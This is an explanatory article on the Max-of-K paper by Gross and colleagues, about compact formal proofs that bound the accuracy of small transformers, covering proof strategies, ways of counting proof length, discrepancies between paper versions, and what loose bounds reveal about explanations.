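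This trick accounts for the difference between the average bounds of 0.349 and 0.702 mentioned earlier. The algebra applies to any network, so the trick may not contain much insight, but using it well requires knowing which variable a path hardly depends on. Gross and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which any function of y can replace the average. They suggest the first layer of a singular value decomposition as one alternative.

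### Approximating the matrices

The proofs described so far still multiply out the tables for attention, copying and the direct path. Each table has v² entries, and each entry takes about d operations, so the number of operations grows as v²d. The remaining sub-cubic strategies are meant to avoid this for the attention table and the direct path.

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices, and almost all of it is a single component that measures the size of a number. One can compute that component from the four matrices in about vd² operations, without writing out the full table. The proof then uses the component exactly and has to bound the remainder.

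Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result of softmax, so only the differences between entries in the same row of the leftover can affect it. The proof therefore needs a bound on the largest difference between two entries in a row. One method uses the leftover's largest singular value σ, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Two entries in a row can differ by at most √2 σ. Gross and colleagues usually got tighter bounds from another method, which they call the max row-diff trick.

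Suppose that the leftover is a product AB. Each row of AB is a weighted sum of the rows of B, and the weights are the entries of a row a of A. The spread of the sum, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest, can't exceed the spreads of the rows of B added up with the same weights, ignoring signs:

spread of aB ≤ |a₁| × (spread of row 1 of B) + |a₂| × (spread of row 2 of B) + …

The program calculates the spread of each row of B once and reuses it for every row of A. If A is a 64 × 32 matrix and B is a 32 × 64 matrix, this takes roughly 4,000 operations, while multiplying A by B takes about 131,000.

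The limit can be exact or very loose. Let a = (1, 1). If the rows of B are (0, 3) and (0, 2), then aB = (0, 5), whose spread is 5, and the limit is 3 + 2 = 5. If the rows are (0, 3) and (3, 0), then aB = (3, 3), whose spread is 0, but the limit is 6. The trick does not account for rows cancelling, and one would have to multiply the matrices to know whether they do.

In the network they studied most closely, the researchers removed the strongest layers from all four factors and compared several limits on what remained. The true largest difference within a row was 1.85. The singular value of the product gave a limit of 10.7, and the row-difference trick gave 5.67. One step in the size of a number changes the same score by about 7. (The earlier figure of 1.236 is this change after the network divides the scores by √32.) The limit of 5.67 is less than one step, so the proof can still establish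 which numbers attract more attention.

Applying the trick repeatedly to a product of several matrices also lets the program avoid multiplying any of the large ones together. The computation needed to handle the leftover then grows only as vd, about as fast as the number of weights in the network. The paper calls these strategies quadratic. But each application ignores more cancellation, and for the same network the limit rises to 97, or about 14 steps in size. With that much uncertainty, a proof can establish which number gets the most attention only if the largest is far above the rest. In 39% of all sequences, the largest number is at least 14 above the other three, which is roughly consistent with the quadratic strategies' average bounds of around 0.3.

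The row-difference trick works in a single step for the direct path, which is a product of only two matrices. Nobody found a comparable shortcut for the copying table. The proof must show that each number raises its own logit above all the others, and bounding how much a row varies doesn't help with that. Gross and colleagues thought a shortcut would need a more elaborate geometric algorithm, so all hundred sub-cubic strategies multiply this table out in full.

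These methods make up the hundred combinations. Of the ten ways to handle the leftover attention scores, two multiply out the table, five need computation that grows as vd², and three apply the row-difference trick repeatedly. Of the five ways to handle the direct path, two are exact and three approximate. The researchers included one of the exact ones only for comparison, since it can never do better than the other. There are two ways to add up the paths, with and without the mean-plus-difference trick.

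### The results for four numbers

The table shows the average bound over the 151 networks and its standard deviation. The figures come from the December 2024 revision of the paper by Gross and colleagues, and several differ from those in the June version. Operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Bound | Operations | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 2⁴⁷ | vᵏ⁺¹kd |
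| Cubic | 0.953 ± 0.009 | 2²⁵ | v³k² |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ | v²k² + v²d |
| Sub-cubic, no mean-plus-difference trick | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ | v²k² + v²d |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 2²² | v²k² + vd² + v²d |
| Low-rank QK, singular values only | 0.284 ± 0.072 | 2²² | v²k² + vd² + v²d |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 ± 0.062 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd + v²d |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 ± 0.060 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d |
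| Quadratic QK | 0.316 ± 0.037 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd + v²d |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 ± 0.036 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd + v²d |

The cubic proof's bound is less than five percentage points below the brute-force bound. The best sub-cubic proof's bound is another 25 points lower, and that proof is only 16 times shorter than the cubic one.

Below that, the approximations lower the bound further without visibly reducing the computation, partly because the networks are so small. With v = 64 and d = 32, multiplying out the attention table takes only about twice as many operations as finding its strongest layer from the factors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768, it would take about 65 times as many. But the copying table would still need v²d operations. As long as it does, shortcuts for the attention table and the direct path can remove at most two of the three large multiplications,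 however big the network is.

Using singular values alone for the direct path gives a much weaker bound than any row in the table. The average bound is 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably inputs in which all four numbers are the same, which the program checks without approximating the direct path. There are 64 such inputs, and the networks fail to copy roughly the seven smallest numbers, which leaves about 57. If so, the proof fails on every input that contains at least two different numbers, even though the direct path contributes almost nothing to what the network does.

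The same method can give very different bounds for different networks. The researchers proved a bound of 0.784 for the network they studied most closely, using the row-difference trick on the attention table and the mean-plus-difference trick on the sum. The average bound for this method was 0.661.

### Longer inputs

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to see whether the proofs would still work on inputs too long for brute force. Three groups of 151 pick the largest of five, ten and twenty numbers, respectively, from the same vocabulary of 64, and a fourth group picks the largest of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 128. The researchers reused the proof strategies, and the cubic proof took less than two minutes even for twenty numbers.

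| K | True accuracy | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound without the mean-plus-difference trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.486 |

The true accuracies for five or more numbers are estimated from samples, because nobody could run the networks on every input. The bounds don't depend on these estimates. For twenty numbers, a short computation proves that the average network answers at least 88.4% of about 10³⁶ possible inputs correctly, which sampling can't prove.

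The cubic bound is about seven percentage points lower for networks that take twenty numbers than for those that take four, while the true accuracy is nearly the same. Near ties are a likely reason. When K numbers are drawn at random from 64, the largest is on average about 64/(K + 1) above the next largest. This gap is roughly 13 for four numbers but only 3 for twenty, so more of the inputs contain a number close to the largest, and the proofs tend to fail on those inputs. The standard deviation of the cubic bound across networks also rises, from 0.009 to 0.040.

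The mean-plus-difference trick improves the bound less for longer inputs. It adds 35 percentage points when the input has four numbers and fewer than 8 when it has twenty. Gross and colleagues don't explain this drop, but part of it comes from the simpler version improving between four and ten numbers.

When the vocabulary doubles from 64 to 128 tokens and each input still has ten numbers, the cubic proof becomes eight times as long, rising from 2²⁸ to 2³¹ operations, and its bound falls from 0.914 to 0.882. The sub-cubic proof doubles in length, from 2²³ to 2²⁴ operations, and its bound falls from 0.674 to 0.622. The cubic proof is 32 times as long as the sub-cubic one at 64 tokens and 128 times as long at 128 tokens.

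## How to count the length of a proof

The length of a proof depends on what is counted, how it is counted, and which parts of the work are left out. The first version of the Max-of-K paper, from June 2024, gave the length of the brute-force proof for four numbers as 2⁴⁰ operations. The December revision gives 2⁴⁷, which is 128 times as long, for networks of the same size with the same 16.8 million inputs.

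### What one could count

There are at least five ways to count the length of a proof. The table applies each to two of the proofs for inputs of four numbers, where v is the vocabulary size, k is the input length and d is the network's width.

| Measure | What it counts | Brute force | Cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Additions and multiplications in the program C | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ |
| Growth rate | How the FLOPs rise as the network and its inputs grow | vᵏ⁺¹kd | v³k² |
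| Checking trace | Elementary logical steps in a full record of the check | A multiple of the FLOPs | A multiple of the FLOPs |
| Proof term | Symbols in the written proof, if the checker can run programs | The weights and a few lines | The weights and a longer program |
| Certificate | Extra data supplied with the proof | None | None |

Gross and colleagues define length as the length of a trace of C, and estimate it by FLOPs and by growth rate. A trace in the language of set theory would be much longer than the FLOP count, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes hundreds of single-digit steps and each of those takes several logical inferences. This would lengthen all the proofs by roughly the same factor, but a proof that consists mostly of softmaxes would grow more than one that consists mostly of matrix multiplications, because an exponential takes many more elementary steps than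 an addition.

They leave out the soundness argument because, they say, any reasonable one would be much shorter than even the list of weights. This is doubtful for a network with 8,320 weights. The argument for the cubic proof takes several pages of lemmas, and a version detailed enough for a machine to check could easily need more than 8,320 symbols. But the omission makes little difference here, because the sub-cubic traces already contain about two million operations and one soundness argument covers all 151 networks.

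Gross started with the growth rate when he designed the proofs. He told Filan that he would first decide, for example, that a proof should be at most cubic in the vocabulary size, and then work out what the proof could do within that limit. A cubic limit allows one case per combination of query token, largest number and largest remaining number. It also allows one per combination of query token, largest number and possible output. He could make these choices without counting operations.

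But a proof's growth rate depends on which quantity is growing. The sub-cubic proofs take about v²k² + v²d operations. With twenty numbers, k² is 400 and d is 32, so the first term is much larger than the matrix multiplications that the cleverer strategies avoid. All the sub-cubic strategies in the published table for twenty numbers round to 2²⁴ operations, while their average bounds range from 0.561 to nearly zero.

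One could also measure the size of the explanation itself, as with a compressed file. Gross warned Filan against confusing this with proof length, because the thing to compress is the trace of running the network on every input, and that trace can get shorter while the description of the network gets longer. In a made-up example, a layer with a million weights uses all of them on every input. Its replacement has 20 million weights in 20,000 groups, of which only 50 are active on any one input. The description is 20 times longer, but each input takes 50,000 multiplications instead of a million. Even if the checker has to read all 20 million weights once, the larger layer gives a shorter total trace once there are at least 22 inputs.

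### Which proof systems qualify

Proof length also depends on the formal system. Gross and colleagues permit any system in which checking time grows linearly with proof length, so short proofs are quick to check. Their examples are ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) and the logic behind the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

The rule excludes dependent type theory, the kind of logic behind the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), which Gross helps to develop. The reason is that proofs in such systems can leave out the steps that show two expressions are equal. In ordinary arithmetic, addition can be defined by two rules: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Proving that 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 from these rules takes about a thousand steps, and the written proof contains all of them. In Coq, the checker treats two expressions as the same if they compute to the same value. The whole proof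 is then a single word meaning "both sides are equal", and the checker does the thousand steps without recording them.

Coq users exploit this in a technique called proof by reflection. Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 2005, relies on it to check hundreds of map configurations. Applied to a neural network, it would work like this:

1. Write the bound computation C as a program in Coq's own language.
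2. Prove once that C's output is a valid bound for any weights.
3. To show that a particular network scores at least 0.95, cite that theorem and add the one-word proof that C's output for these weights is at least 0.95.
4. The checker runs C to confirm the last claim.

These are the soundness argument and the computation again, but the written proof omits the computation. If we measured length by counting the symbols in this proof term, the brute-force proof would be one of the shortest, since its program is only a few lines long. Its bound is also perfectly tight, so it would dominate every proof that uses the network's structure, and studying the network would only make the score worse.

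Gross and colleagues allow type theory if one measures the trace of the checking process instead of the size of the term. Gross gave Filan the same choice between using a first-order system and measuring checking time.

### Counting operations without doing them

To estimate FLOPs, Gross and colleagues ran their programs on what they call phantom tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a phantom tensor stores only the array's dimensions. When the program multiplies a 64 × 32 array by a 32 × 64 one, the phantom version records that the result is 64 × 64 and adds the number of operations to a running total. Each of the 4,096 entries takes 32 multiplications and 31 additions, so the product takes about 2¹⁸ operations.

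This method can count the operations in a computation that nobody could carry out, such as brute force for twenty numbers. But because it uses only dimensions, it can't determine which way a program branches when the choice depends on the values. The paper describes its counts as approximate, and its tables round them to the nearest power of two, so a figure of 2²¹ could mean anything from 1.5 million to 3 million operations.

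Gross and colleagues make an exception for singular value decomposition, counting only the computation needed to verify the result and not the repeated improvement used to find it. The verifier checks that the two sets of directions are each orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length 1, and that multiplying the factors gives back the original matrix. In exact arithmetic this check would usually fail, because a computer can rarely store the true values exactly. A complete proof would have to allow a small tolerance and bound its effect, which is part of the rounding problem that Gross and colleagues leave to future work.

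### Why search is free

Only the time it takes to verify a proof counts toward its length. Gross told Filan that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, however hard it was to find. The time researchers spend studying a network doesn't count. By the same reasoning, neither does the time a computer spends training an auxiliary model that helps with the proof or finding a complicated string that the proof includes.

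Such a string is a certificate. For example, in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by writing down two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, and multiplying them. He reportedly said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone can check the product in a few minutes, so the proof is short by any of the measures that count checking.

The checker still has to read the certificate, which adds to the trace, so the certificate can never be longer than the trace. In the sub-cubic proofs, the certificate is the table of gaps. It has at most about 6,300 entries, each between 1 and 63, and fits in less than 5 kilobytes, compared with 33 kilobytes for the weights.

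Gross described a far larger certificate to Filan, for a proof about a language model. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe the model's internal activity, across all its layers at once, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The proof would include the entire dataset in encoded form, listing the active features and their strengths for every token. Producing these lists requires running the model on all the data and recording its internal activity, which takes at least as much computation as the brute-force proof, but this computation doesn't count toward the proof's length. The checker decodes the lists into the model's final layer to find the performance the crosscoder predicts, then bounds how far the real model could depart from that prediction. Gross estimated that computing this bound would take roughly as much computation as running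 the model once, multiplied by the square of the number of features. This is less than brute force requires only if the number of dataset entries exceeds the square of the number of features.

When the work of finding a certificate isn't counted, a large certificate lets someone move work from checking to searching, wherever checking is easier than searching. Including the finished copying table as a certificate would spare the checker from multiplying the matrices, but the checker would still have to confirm that the table is their product. No known deterministic method can do this in time proportional to the table's size, though methods that use random numbers can. More generally, a claim that a network is right on millions of inputs has no single witness, unlike a claim that a number is composite, which one pair of factors can certify. Computer scientists expect that many claims about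 what a circuit does on all of its inputs have no short certificates.

Under this policy, two proofs with the same length and bound get the same score, even if one took an afternoon of computer time to find and the other took a year. Anyone who cares about the difference would have to report the search time as a third number. Gross and colleagues give only a rough figure of less than 1,000 processor-hours for all the experiments in the paper combined.

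### A shortcut that lengthens the proof

Measures can disagree about which of two proofs is shorter. The length of the low-rank QK proof grows more slowly than that of the plain sub-cubic proof, because it replaces a v²d step with a vd² step. It also leaves less unexplained, about 2¹² numbers compared with 2¹³. But in the December figures it takes more operations, 2²² compared with 2²¹, and gives a looser bound, so the plain proof dominates it when length is measured in FLOPs.

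The charge for verifying a decomposition may account for this. Call the two factors of the attention table A (64 × 32) and B (32 × 64). Multiplying them takes 131,072 multiplications. To verify a decomposition of AB without multiplying it out, a proof can supply two sets of directions, U and V, and two small matrices, X and Y. The checker then confirms five things:

| Check | Multiplications |
|---|---|
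| U has perpendicular columns of length 1 | 65,536 |
| V has perpendicular columns of length 1 | 65,536 |
| A = UX | 65,536 |
| B = YVᵀ | 65,536 |
| XY is the list of strengths | 32,768 |
| Total | 294,912 |

By this method, the shortcut takes 2.25 times as many multiplications as the product it replaces, and the program still has to bound the leftover scores. For a vocabulary of size v and a width of d, the shortcut takes 4vd² + d³ multiplications and the product takes v²d, so the shortcut takes fewer once the vocabulary is more than about 4.2 times the width, or at least 136 for a width of 32. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768, the shortcut would take about one-sixteenth as many multiplications as the product.

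Even then, the whole proof would be at most a third shorter, because the attention table is only one of its three large products. A saving of that size often doesn't change the length when it is rounded to a power of two.

Rounding also obscures the size of the reversal. Lengths that round to 2²¹ and 2²² could be almost equal or differ by a factor of nearly four. In another version of the paper, Gross and colleagues give average bounds of 0.795 for the low-rank proof and 0.820 for the other, and round both lengths to 2²¹. The two lengths also round to the same power of two in each of the four groups of networks with longer inputs, where the low-rank bound is between 1.4 and 2.8 percentage points lower. The low-rank proof is thus consistently looser, but the rounded lengths don't show how much longer it is, and for most groups they don't show whether it is longer at all.

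### Two versions of the same table

The June and December figures for four numbers differ in both columns:

| Proof | Operations, June | Operations, December | Bound, June | Bound, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2²⁵ | 0.9845 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2²¹ | 0.832 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, no mean-plus-difference trick | 2²¹ | 2²¹ | 0.758 | 0.349 |
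| Low-rank QK | 2²¹ | 2²² | 0.806 | 0.675 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 2²¹ | 0.662 | 0.633 |
| Quadratic QK | 2²¹ | 2²¹ | 0.407 | 0.316 |

The network is small enough to check the brute-force figure by hand. Running it on one input of four tokens takes the following operations, if one counts each multiplication and each addition separately and does every step for all four tokens:

| Step | Operations |
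|---|---|
| Turning the four tokens into lists of 32 numbers | 16,384 |
| Applying the attention head's four 32 × 32 matrices | 32,768 |
| Computing the scores and the weighted averages | 2,048 |
| Producing the logits | 16,384 |
| Total | 67,584 |

This is almost exactly 2¹⁶ operations per input, or 2⁴⁰ for all 2²⁴ inputs. A more efficient program would look up the lists in a table and compute logits only for the last token, needing only about 25,000 operations per input. The June figure therefore looks right, or if anything too high.

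The December figure implies 2²³ operations per input. By the paper's growth rate, the number of operations per input should be proportional to the input's length, so it should be about five times higher for twenty numbers than for four. The published totals make it about 32 times higher. A count of 2¹⁹ × k² operations per input reproduces the totals for all five groups of networks after rounding. Only the attention step's operation count grows with the square of the input length, and that step needs about 128 operations for each pair of tokens, not the half a million this formula implies. The most likely explanation is that the revised counter greatly overcounts the operations in attention when it runs the network as a whole.

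The running time also suggests 2⁴⁰ operations rather than 2⁴⁷. Gross told Filan that brute force for four numbers takes a minute or a minute and a half. For 2⁴⁰ operations, that is 12 to 18 billion per second, an ordinary speed for a processor. For 2⁴⁷, it would be about two trillion per second, which normally requires a graphics card, and the paper says the networks were too small to need one.

With 2¹⁶ operations per input, the no-understanding baseline at a given proof length is 128 times higher than under the December figures, up to a cap at the true accuracy. The cubic proof's 2²⁵ operations are enough to run the network on 512 sequences instead of four, so the baseline bound at that length is 0.003%. The cubic proof is about 33,000 times shorter than brute force, rather than four million times. For twenty numbers, the same hand count gives about 2¹³⁸ operations for brute force, compared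 with the published 2¹⁴⁸. This is still about 2⁶⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, so brute force remains impractical.

The bounds fell after June by about three percentage points for the cubic proof and 13 for the best sub-cubic one, probably because the researchers found and closed a gap in an argument. Counting operations differently cannot alter a bound, and switching to dividing by the true accuracy would raise the figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The networks seem to be the same, since their average accuracy and its spread are identical in both versions, as is the bound of 3.38 × 10⁻⁶ from the strategy that uses only singular values for the direct path. That leaves the programs or the arguments behind them. If the June programs had been sound, their higher bounds would still hold, and there would be little reason to publish lower ones.

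If so, the error is in the part of the proof that the length doesn't count. A computer can rerun the trace, but so far only people have checked the soundness arguments.

### Caching

If the cubic program did not store its tables and reuse them, it would have to run the network on each of its 178,816 cases. At 67,584 operations per case, that would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations, or roughly 2³³. Caching makes the proof about 350 times shorter without changing the cases, the bound or the explanation.

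Brute force can also store intermediate results. The proof first calculates the attention table, the direct path, and what the head copies from each token in each of the four positions. Running the network on a sequence then takes about 600 operations to look up four scores, average four lists of 64 numbers and add the direct path. The complete brute-force proof takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ operations, slightly fewer than the cubic proof without caching, and its bound is perfect. For sequences of four numbers, storing intermediate results therefore saves about as many operations as the argument about pure sequences.

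Caching requires no knowledge of what the weights do. It depends only on the architecture, which has only matrix multiplication before and after the softmax, so a fair baseline for "no understanding" should arguably include it. With caching included, the cubic proof is about 300 times shorter than brute force, and the baseline reaches 0.3% at the cubic proof's length. The cubic proof's lead is then much smaller than the published one, though 0.3% is still far below its 95.3%.

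Longer inputs restore the advantage. Cached brute force still has to visit every sequence, so its length still grows exponentially with the input.

### Axioms, algorithms and machines

The rule about linear checking time leaves the choice of axioms open, and in theory that choice can change the length of a proof enormously. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger logical system can shorten some proofs by more than any given computable function. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in system S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." A proof that short would make the sentence false, so if S is consistent, no such proof exists and the sentence is true. The sentence can be proved in S, but only with at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, for example by ruling out every shorter candidate. In a stronger system with an axiom stating that S is consistent, the argument that the sentence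 is true is itself a proof, only a few lines long.

The choice of axioms probably doesn't affect the length of the Max-of-K proofs. Their soundness arguments use elementary algebra, which all the permitted systems can handle, and a given program takes the same steps whatever the axioms are. A stronger system could help only by proving the soundness of a new, faster program that a weaker system can't prove sound. This would move the true frontier, not the points already on the plot. However, everyone has to agree on the axioms before seeing the network. Otherwise somebody could add "this network's accuracy is at least 99.9%" as an axiom and claim a one-line proof.

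Better algorithms have a more practical effect. Gross and colleagues count matrix multiplication "in the obvious way", which takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, and by applying it repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix he reduced the growth to about n²·⁸¹. The best methods known today reach about n²·³⁷, but only for matrices far too large to be practical. Faster multiplication would shorten the proofs that multiply out their tables more than those that avoid doing so, so part of a shortcut's apparent reduction in length depends on current multiplication algorithms. It would also narrow the gap between the plain sub-cubic proof and its low-rank variants.

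The length of a proof could also be measured by the time or electricity needed to check it. Brute force repeats identical operations on millions of inputs, which processors do very efficiently. A program that works through irregular cases spends much of its time fetching data and determining the next step. The cubic proof for twenty numbers takes 2²⁹ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than the hand count for brute force with four numbers, but the paper reports only that it finished in under two minutes, while brute force took a minute or so. If the cubic proof took close to two minutes, each of its operations took thousands of times longer than a brute-force operation. A measure based on time or electricity could therefore shrink the advantage of the structured proofs considerably, and would change with each new generation of hardware.

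### How large a difference has to be

Changing the measure of length multiplies each proof's length by some factor. If the largest factor is at most r times the smallest, any two proofs whose lengths differ by a factor of more than r keep their order. When the measure changes from FLOPs to steps in a checking trace, r is probably modest, because all the proofs use similar arithmetic. When it changes from FLOPs to running time, r could be in the thousands. The table shows how large r can be before the order in each of the main comparisons could change.

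| Comparison | Ratio of lengths, as published | Ratio if brute force also uses caching |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force to cubic, twenty numbers | 2¹¹⁹ | 2¹⁰² |
| Brute force to cubic, four numbers | 2²² | 2⁸ |
| Cubic to sub-cubic, ten numbers and 128 tokens | 2⁷ | 2⁷ |
| Cubic to sub-cubic, four numbers | 2⁴ | 2⁴ |
| Low-rank QK to plain sub-cubic, four numbers | 2¹ | 2¹ |

For twenty numbers, brute force is longer than the cubic proof under any measure that counts the computation, whatever the hardware or algorithm. It could be shorter only under a measure that ignores the computation, such as the size of a proof term in Coq. For four numbers, the cubic proof should still be shorter in any sensible count of logical steps, but it might take longer to run.

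The sixteenfold difference in length between the cubic and sub-cubic proofs for four numbers is more sensitive to how length is counted, though it widens as the vocabulary grows. The differences in length among the hundred sub-cubic strategies are too small to mean anything at this size, so it is safer to treat them all as having the same length and compare only their bounds, which don't depend on the counting method.

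## What a loose bound says about an explanation

A proof's bound doesn't depend on how the proof's length is counted. But the bound can be loose for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the explanation. Tightness is the bound b divided by the network's true average score. The Max-of-K networks are accurate, so this division hardly changes b, but for a network that is right only half the time, a bound of 0.45 would have a tightness of 0.9.

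### What tightness depends on

Because the proofs bound each group of inputs separately, the overall bound is a weighted average:

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the probability of drawing an input from group i, and bᵢ is a score that no input in the group falls below. A different input distribution changes only the weights, but that can change the tightness a great deal. Suppose a proof shows that the network is correct on every sequence with a clear largest number and counts all near ties as failures, while the network gets 99% of near ties and all other sequences right. If near ties make up 10% of the inputs, the tightness is 0.90/0.999, or 0.90. If they make up 60%, the tightness is 0.40/0.994, or 0.40, for the same network and explanation. Gross and colleagues warn that a proof designed for the training distribution may also do too little checking on inputs that have become common.

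The bound also depends on how the inputs are grouped. When the score is accuracy, bᵢ is 1 if the program can verify that the network gets every input in the group right, and 0 otherwise. One input that it can't verify in a group of 1,000 therefore removes all 1,000 from the bound. Splitting the group into ten equal parts would limit the loss to 100 inputs, but the program would have to do ten checks instead of one.

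Accuracy also doesn't reflect errors in the explanation that are smaller than the right answer's lead over the next-highest answer. A crude explanation can therefore give a tight bound when the network's leads are large, and even an accurate explanation can give a loose one when they are small.

Log-loss would reflect these errors, because it depends on the size of the lead. But Gross and colleagues note that the sub-cubic proofs would then have to bound the loss on near ties, which they now count as wrong. This could make the bound much looser. Suppose near ties make up 7% of the inputs, and the proof can show only that a wrong answer leads by at most 16 on each. The loss on such an input could then be about 16, which adds 1.1 to the bound on the average loss. The networks' actual average loss in training is about 0.004, so a proof that guarantees 93% accuracy could give a loss bound almost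 300 times the actual loss.

### Three causes of a loose bound

Even when the distribution and the score are fixed, a loose bound can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that it is right but nobody knows how to bound what it leaves out without a lot of computation.

A wrong explanation of the QK matrix would give a loose bound. When the component for the size of a number is removed, the largest remaining singular value is about 13, and the singular-value method described earlier limits the remainder's effect on attention scores to about 18, or between two and three steps in size. If somebody proposed an unrelated component instead, the remainder would keep the original strength of about 7,800, and the limit would be about 11,000. The proof would still be valid, but it could establish almost nothing about attention, and the bound would be close to 0.

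A bound can be loose because the explanation lacks a fact that the proof needs. In the sub-cubic proofs, using the fact that some terms hardly depend on the query token doubled the average bound. Gross described another example to Filan, a network that adds numbers in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap round as on a clock. Its neurons approximate an integral, much as a row of boxes approximates the area under a curve. The approximation is good because boxes that are too tall make up for boxes that are too short. The researchers know where the boxes are but not why their errors cancel, so they can't use the cancellation in the proof, and the bound is loose. Gross said that whenever he got stuck compressing a proof, he looked more closely and found that he had not understood that part of the network.

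Tightness alone can't separate these causes, but other tests can help. If researchers delete the remainder and accuracy drops, the explanation is wrong or has left out something important. If accuracy holds, they can compute the remainder in full, however much computation that takes, to see whether it is small. The explanation of the QK circuit does well on both tests. Gross told Filan he thought that keeping only the main component improved the network's performance, and the full computation shows a small remainder. The looseness this remainder adds is therefore due to how the proof bounds it.

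### The singular-value experiment

Gross and colleagues tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound by comparing each network's tightness with the ratio of the QK matrix's first singular value to its second. For the four-number networks, the ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. Each strategy produces proofs of about the same length for every network in a group, so length can't explain the differences in tightness.

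The table gives the results for the strategy with the clearest trend. R² is the share of the variation in tightness that a straight line accounts for.

| Numbers in the input | Vocabulary | Gain in tightness per 100 points of the ratio | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.020 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.009 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.010 | 0.22 |

The trend goes in the same direction in all five groups, and with 151 networks in each, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the effect is small. For the four-number networks, a ratio of 750 instead of 620 raises the expected tightness from about 0.56 to 0.59. In every group, more than half of the variation has other causes.

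The trend may also follow partly from how the proof works. The strategy's label, "svd" (singular value decomposition), suggests that the proof bounds the remainder by its largest singular value. After the proof removes the first component, that value is the second singular value of the original matrix, so a larger second value automatically loosens the bound. The correlation would then show that the bound depends on how much the explanation leaves out, but would be weaker evidence that it depends on whether the explanation is correct.

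All the networks also use the same algorithm. The experiment compares how closely one correct explanation fits each network, but it doesn't test a wrong explanation for contrast. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

### How small errors compound

After removing the strongest layers from the four factors of the QK matrix, Gross and colleagues could see no clear pattern in what remained. They call such remainders structureless noise. A short proof has to limit how much the four remainders together change the difference between two attention scores, without multiplying them out. The table compares the limits given earlier, and one more, with the true value:

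| Method | Limit | Multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 1 |
| Row-difference trick, applied once | 5.67 | 3 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 6 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors | 43 | 23 |
| Row-difference trick, applied repeatedly | 97 | 52 |

The singular values show where the excess comes from. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector, and for the four remainders it is about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Without further information, a proof has to assume that each matrix's output points in the direction that the next one stretches most, so that the product could stretch a vector by 4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 4, or about 30. The actual product stretches a vector by at most 7.6, because these directions don't line up.

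This is a fourfold overestimate across three joins between matrices, or a factor of about 1.6 per join. If a deeper network had the same overestimate at every join, the total would be roughly 100-fold after ten joins and 10,000-fold after twenty. The limit based on the whole product is still too high because 7.6 is the stretch for the most harmful combination of all 64 tokens, while the proof only needs to compare two tokens at a time.

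According to the paper's main text, approximating the factors separately gives a worst-case error "orders of magnitude" larger than the real one, and the resulting accuracy bound is trivial. The figures for this network are lower, at 23 and 52 times the true value, and the quadratic strategies still prove an average accuracy of about 0.3.

Filan asked why one shouldn't simply multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this wouldn't take much compute, even for a large network with a vocabulary of 50,000. But most networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, so there is no single product to compute, and a proof has to consider all the ways those steps might interact. Gross agreed with Filan that this is basically as much work as running the network on every input.

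### Nearly perpendicular vectors

Gross's simplest example of the problem is a collection of random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. The dot product measures their overlap. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Among 10,000 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions, where every entry is either 1/32 or −1/32 so that each vector has length 1, a typical overlap is about ±0.03, and the largest of the 50 million overlaps is probably about 0.17. But to be certain, one has to compute all of them, which takes about 51 billion multiplications, while just reading the vectors takes about 10 million steps. Sampling some of the pairs isn't enough for a proof, because the vectors in an unsampled pair might be almost identical. Gross told Filan that a much faster check would require solving open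 problems in theoretical computer science.

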